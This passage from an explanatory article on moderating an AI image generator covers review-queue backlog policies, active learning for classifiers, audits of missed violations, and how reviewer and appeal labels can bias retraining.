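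Alternatively, the platform can decide in advance what to do with the 1,960 cases a day that reviewers can't reach. The table assumes, for illustration, that 10% of them break the rules.

| Policy | What happens to the 1,960 cases | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default | Software refuses 196 violations and 1,764 permitted requests | Users with permitted requests, such as the teacher |
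| Allow by default | 1,764 users get a permitted picture, and 196 violations get through | People whom the forbidden pictures depict or reach |
| Narrow the band | Software refuses the higher-scoring cases and allows the lower-scoring ones | Both groups, in the cases where a review would have helped least |
| Put severe or urgent cases first | Ordinary cases stay in the queue | Users with ordinary cases, whose wait keeps growing |
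| Use a second model | Another model decides some cases before they reach a person | The platform, for the computing, and anyone the model gets wrong |

Whether to refuse or allow by default depends on the category. If a missed violation counts as 100 units of harm and a wrong refusal as 5, as in the earlier example for gore, allowing all 1,960 cases causes 19,600 units of harm and refusing them causes 8,820, so refusing is the better default. Allowing is better for mildly revealing swimwear, where a missed violation counts as 10 units, because it causes 1,960 units of harm while refusing again causes 8,820.

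Allowing by default also gives people a reason to attack the queue. Someone who wants a forbidden picture could send thousands of doubtful requests, wait until the reviewers fall behind, and then request that picture. Limiting how many cases each account can have in the queue would make this harder.

Refusing by default also gives the company little reason to hire more reviewers, because users bear the effects of understaffing. If these refusals had their own reason code, managers could count them and see how many people the shortage affects.

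Narrowing the band is better than refusing or allowing whichever cases arrive last, because the platform can keep the cases that benefit most from review. Under the earlier assumptions, including fallible reviewers, a review reduces the expected loss by about 3 for a request that scores 0.05 but by only 0.8 for the teacher's, so hers would be among the first dropped from review.

Reviewing severe cases first makes sense if some mistakes are much worse than others, but ordinary cases may then never be reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that prevents this. A case's priority is the estimated probability that it will escalate, plus a weight α times a term that grows as the case waits. With a larger α, fewer cases missed their deadline, but escalated cases took longer. They also compared strict ranking, in which reviewers finish the most important group of queues before starting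 the next, with a version that reserved 40% of assignments for a less important group. Strict ranking prevented more harm for the time spent when reviewers were scarce, but the shared version did better when there were more reviewers.

Facebook's reasons for ranking cases don't all apply to an image generator. A harmful post can spread while it waits for review, so it makes sense to rank posts by predicted views. A picture that the generator holds back can't spread, and the delay harms the user instead. If the platform releases the picture before reviewing it, the picture can spread too.

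A second model can reduce the queue quickly if it is accurate enough on difficult cases. It has to settle 28% of the 7,000 daily cases to stop the backlog growing, and at that level reviewers would still have no spare time. If it settled a third, reviewers would receive about 4,670 cases a day and the average wait would fall to under four minutes.

The platform could also ask its 14 reviewers to work faster. To get through 7,000 cases a day, each would have to decide 500, or one every 43 seconds instead of every minute. The queue would stop growing, but the faster pace would strain the reviewers, and any mistakes they made by rushing would harm users.

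## How do review outcomes change the classifier, the thresholds and the policy?

When a reviewer approves the history teacher's request for a picture of a wounded soldier, the platform can make the picture. It can also use the decision to improve how it handles later requests, by moving a threshold, retraining the classifier or rewriting a rule. One approval justifies only making the picture. If the classifier is calibrated, about 800 of every 1,000 requests scored 0.20 are permissible, so approving her request isn't evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

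### Choosing the right repair

Once the platform has many case records like the teacher's, it can compare them to see which of the other repairs it needs.

Moving a threshold makes sense if the scores are wrong by a similar amount for every kind of request. Suppose reviewers find violations in only 50 of 1,000 cases scored 0.20, and the other scores are also about four times too high. The platform meant to send people every request with a probability of violation between 0.014 and 0.25. It should therefore move the review band to scores between 0.056 and 1, which means that software should no longer refuse any of these requests by itself. (Dividing every score by four and leaving the thresholds alone would have the same effect.)

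Retraining is the better fix if the classifier gives the same score to two groups with very different rates of violation. Suppose reviewers find 200 violations among 1,000 cases scored 0.20. The score predicts that rate, so a calibration check alone would miss the problem. But 300 of the requests were for history lessons and included only 3 violations, while the other 700 included 197. No threshold can separate the groups, because their scores are identical. A retrained classifier might score the lessons at 0.01 and the rest at 0.28. If the platform kept its original review band, it would then allow the lesson requests and refuse the others, and neither group would need a reviewer.

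Retraining the classifier or changing the thresholds doesn't help if the rule is unclear. Two reviewers agreed about the teacher's request, so that case gives no reason to rewrite the policy. But for pictures of a soldier who has lost a leg, reviewers might split evenly or choose "cannot decide". If the platform trained its classifier on those decisions, the classifier would learn from effectively random labels. Once someone has settled the rule, reviewers have to decide the old cases again.

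Pinterest, where people collect and share images, uses a similar diagnosis for hosted content. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often the people or models that label content agree with each other and with experts. Low agreement among the labelers points to an unclear policy or poor training. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood the same rule, and the company needs to retrain them on it.

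Pinterest's experts also study widely viewed items that repeatedly appear as violations in the company's daily samples. They sort these items into unclear policy, new threats and false detections (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Unclear policy leads to a clarification, new threats go to the enforcement teams, and false detections help improve the labelling model's instructions and test set.

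If a platform's language model applies the written policy directly, the platform can revise the policy instead of retraining the model, as Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* points out. But a sentence added to allow images for history lessons may also let through gore that someone has described as history. The platform should test the new wording on past cases before using it.

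### OpenAI's training loop

OpenAI described its own retraining process in detail in 2022, for a classifier that read only text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, had to deal with the rarity of violations. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so a person who labelled 10,000 random prompts would find about four. They therefore used active learning, which means choosing the cases whose labels should teach the classifier most. The process works like this:

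1. OpenAI takes a large random sample of real traffic, masks personal information and scores the sample with its latest classifier.
2. It selects cases for labelling in three ways at once. It picks some at random, some because they score highly, and some because they score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. It adjusts the mix so that common kinds of text don't crowd out rare ones. The weights follow the square root of the number of samples, so a kind that is 100 times as common gets only ten times the weight.
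4. Annotators label the selected cases. In regular meetings, staff discuss cases on which annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagree, and then clarify the instructions.
5. Auditors check 20 cases in each category. Ten are cases that annotators labelled as violations, which can reveal false positives. The other ten are cases that the classifier scored above 50%, which can reveal violations that annotators missed.
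6. OpenAI looks for wrong labels by splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half. Each model then scores the half it hasn't seen, and OpenAI flags cases where the score and label disagree. If auditors find that more than 30% of a sample of these are mislabelled, annotators label all the flagged cases again.
7. OpenAI retrains the classifier, and staff try to find its weaknesses before release.

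In one such test, staff found that the classifier gave high hate scores to harmless text containing words such as "black". It was supposed to flag hatred of Black people but not "I hate black cats!" OpenAI added synthetic examples written by people and language models to teach it the difference.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. They started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. After each round, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and chose about 2,000 to label. The table shows how often the chosen samples contained violations.

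| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any category | 3.4% | About 40% |

The classifier also improved more with active learning in every category, by up to ten times for rare ones. In a separate comparison, Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic to a training set of public and synthetic text. Scores on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.093 to 0.443 for graphic violence and from 0.532 to 0.640 for violence.

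These are OpenAI's own results from 2022. They don't show which of the three selection methods helped most. The labels also came from annotators working on a training set, so reviewers' decisions in a busy queue might improve a classifier less.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a similar loop for its current moderation model for developers, which also accepts images. The loop combines real data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. OpenAI gave no new figures on how much it helps. The only gain it reported, from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful text after adding 69,000 synthetic examples, comes from the 2022 paper.

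### When active learning misses a whole group

Selecting uncertain cases can make a blind spot worse. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) started a classifier with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 comments that weren't religious hate speech. They then used different selection methods to choose 1,000 more comments to label, and measured how much hate speech about other religious groups the final classifier recognised.

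The classifier recognised only 2% when the method chose the comments with the least certain scores, compared with 17% when comments were chosen at random. The early classifier had apparently scored hateful comments about other groups as clearly harmless, so selecting by uncertainty rarely picked them.

The best method, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. It reached 55%, but more than four in five of the comments the classifier flagged were still not religious hate speech. The result also depends on the task. Almost every method worked well when Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with news articles.

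A review band has much the same weakness as selecting by uncertainty. If a platform's first examples of gore all came from modern battlefields, its classifier might confidently score a medieval execution at 0.001. No reviewer would see the picture, so retraining on reviewers' decisions wouldn't correct the score. OpenAI's random selections offer some protection, but they find rare violations slowly.

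### Community ratings at Civitai

Civitai claims in *From Regex to Real-Time* that its members' image ratings provide "ground truth data" for the whole system and show where its policies need refinement. It gives no accuracy figures for the ratings, or for its classifiers before and after it used them.

Ground truth should mean the correct label under the written policy, but a rating records what a member thinks of a picture. If members rate gory images more leniently than the policy requires, collecting more ratings won't correct the difference. Civitai could measure the difference by having trained staff label a random sample of the rated images without seeing the ratings.

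Civitai also claims to change its policies much faster than before. In April 2025 it needed several new content categories to satisfy payment processors, and it says that adding them took hours with new policy software instead of weeks of engineering. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reported what appears to be the same change, which also banned depictions of self-harm, and likewise attributed it to pressure from payment processors. The figure of weeks is Civitai's estimate of how long the work would have taken with its old system.

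Changing a rule within hours helps if the new rule is right, but a mistake takes effect just as quickly. Civitai says it can test a change on hundreds of images first. If the test included 300 permitted images and the new rule blocked none of them, it could still wrongly block about 1% of permitted images, or 10,000 in every million.

### Finding the mistakes that reviewers never see

Reviewers normally label only the cases that the classifier sends them. If a forbidden request scores 0.001, the platform allows it and nobody records the mistake. If a permitted request scores 0.90, the platform refuses it and records the mistake only if the user appeals.

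Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell from those patients alone how many ill people a first test misses.

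The error rate among reviewed cases can differ from the rate among all cases, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out formally. The classifier's confidence doesn't correct for this difference. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that nobody can check the accuracy of a person or a model on unlabeled cases.

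#### A random audit

A platform can estimate how many violations it misses by having people check some cases at random, whatever their scores. Suppose it allows 980,000 requests without human review, and reviewers then check a random 1,000 of them and find 2 violations. If the rest contain violations at the same rate, the platform missed about 1,960 in all.

An estimate based on only two violations is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 240 to 7,100 missed violations. If the platform caught 4,800 violations among the other 20,000 requests, its recall is about 71%, but anything from 40% to 95% would be consistent with the audit. Checking 10,000 requests and finding 20 violations would narrow the range to about 1,200 to 3,000 missed violations. At a minute each, those checks would take 167 hours.

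The platform can use that time better by checking riskier requests more often, if it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose 50,000 of the allowed requests scored just below the review band, the other 930,000 scored lower, and reviewers check 500 from each group.

| Group | Chance of a check | Violations found | Each one represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the band | 1 in 100 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
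| Lower scores | 1 in 1,860 | 1 | 1,860 | 1,860 |

The weighted estimate is 2,460 missed violations. Ignoring the different chances of being checked would give an estimate of 6,860, based on 7 violations in 1,000 checks. The single violation in the second group accounts for three-quarters of the weighted estimate, so the platform shouldn't make that group's sample too small. The platform also has to give every request some chance of being checked, because weighting can't account for violations in a group that reviewers never check.

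Pinterest has used this kind of weighting every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that depends on its number of views and its risk score, plus a small constant so that even low-scoring items can be picked. The samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. A private image generator would have less reason to weight by views, since often only one person sees the picture.

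Relying too heavily on the risk score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the score in the sampling weights narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the score's fourth power instead made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the score itself, because a few violations with very low chances of selection dominated the estimate.

#### Reviewers' errors in an audit

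When violations are rare, reviewers' false positives can greatly inflate an audit's estimate of how many were missed. If reviewers wrongly call 5% of permitted requests violations, as in the earlier examples, they will flag about 50 permitted requests in a sample of 1,000 along with the 2 real violations. The platform would then estimate about 51,000 missed violations instead of 1,960. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of views involve a violation, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the detected violations are false.

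The standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. If reviewers catch 90% of violations and have a 5% false-positive rate, this gives (0.0517 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.2%, which is the true rate. But if the real false-positive rate were 4.5% and the platform still assumed 5%, the formula would give a negative violation rate. A specialist could instead recheck the 52 flagged cases in about an hour, although that wouldn't find violations the first reviewers missed.

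If Stability AI's moderators review a random sample of unflagged content, the company could estimate how many violations its filters miss. Moderators may find more violations by picking accounts that look suspicious, but they can't extrapolate from those accounts to all unflagged content.

The same audit should cover automatic refusals, because otherwise reviewers label them only when users appeal. A reviewer who finds the teacher's request among them can record a false positive even if the teacher never appealed. If the system refused the request before generating an image, the reviewer can judge only the prompt and any upload.

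Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the review queue for poorly understood types of post, which provides another source of labels. They argue that permanently assigning some reviewers to label training data can waste staff time because the workload changes. In theory and in simulations, their method helps the classifier learn. A platform that also wants to estimate its error rate still needs cases selected with known probabilities.

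### How the feedback can make things worse

Reviewers' mistakes can become training labels. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 requests that the classifier scored 0.20, and 2,000 of them are violations. If reviewers miss 10% of the violations and wrongly block 5% of the permitted requests, they label 2,200 requests as violations, and 400 of those labels (18%) are wrong. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to refuse permitted requests from teachers. It may also learn its own earlier mistakes if reviewers saw its scores and deferred to them.

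One remedy is to have three people label each training case and use the majority verdict. If their mistakes were independent, this would cut the 400 wrong labels to about 58. Tian and colleagues tested majority verdicts on adult content, using experts' labels as the correct answers. With three reviewers instead of one, the share of violations caught rose 4.0 percentage points and the share of permitted items wrongly flagged fell 2.8 points. Pinterest doesn't publish the single reviewer's error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes remained. OpenAI uses its split-data check to find wrong labels, but Markov and colleagues don't report how much this improved the classifier.

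Appeals cause a different problem because they overrepresent mistakes that affect the users most likely to appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly refuses 100 lingerie sellers and 900 teachers. Half of the sellers appeal because their income depends on the pictures, but only 2% of the teachers do. If the platform reverses all of these refusals, 50 for sellers and 18 for teachers, and retrains on them, about three-quarters of the new examples concern lingerie, although sellers suffered only a tenth of the mistakes.

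Weighting would fix this if the platform knew how likely each user was to appeal, but the case record doesn't show how persistent a user is. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* explains that this correction isn't feasible when selection depends on an unobserved factor that is also related to the correct answer. The platform should still correct the cases that users appeal, and can use them to spot problems, but it should estimate error rates from a random sample of refusals. Random sampling rests on well-established statistics, and Pinterest uses it for content that people have viewed, but no image generator is known to have published such an audit of its refusals.

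Labels can also become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose a new version of the violence policy forbids visible amputations even in history lessons. A classifier trained on past approvals of such pictures would now learn the wrong rule. If reviewers recorded that an amputation was visible, the platform can find those cases and change their labels. If they recorded only "permitted", reviewers have to open the pictures again.

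When its policy changes, Pinterest has experts relabel its test set under the new version. Before altering any software, staff can compare the old and new labels to see which ones changed. They then score every reviewer and model against the new labels only. Pinterest has used this method, but Tian and colleagues don't measure how much it improves later decisions. OpenAI's experience suggests that mismatched labels do harm. Markov and colleagues warn that once a classifier has enough properly labelled data, adding academic datasets, which often define violations differently, may make it worse.

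Sometimes the platform isn't allowed to reuse reviewed material. Microsoft says it doesn't train the AI reviewer or other systems on prompts and outputs that go through automated review. This protects customers, but if the automated review shows that a filter misclassified a surgical illustration as gore, the illustration can't be used as a training example.

A platform with such terms may still be able to count mistakes by score and category, which is enough to move a threshold, but retraining requires examples. Staff could write prompts and make pictures that resemble the difficult cases, such as scenes in field hospitals. OpenAI has tested this only with text. Its carefully designed synthetic examples produced the gain for hateful text, but the classifier got worse when OpenAI added unchecked synthetic text amounting to twice its existing training data.

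Removing personal details is another option, and OpenAI does this with its own training data. It is harder with photographs, because the reviewer may have based the decision on the detail the platform would have to remove. If the rule concerns real people or apparent age, for example, blurring the face removes what the classifier needs to learn why the reviewer blocked the picture. The platform could ask users for permission to keep the original, but people who upload family photographs or medical pictures may be the least likely to agree, which would leave few of the pictures the classifier most needs to learn from.
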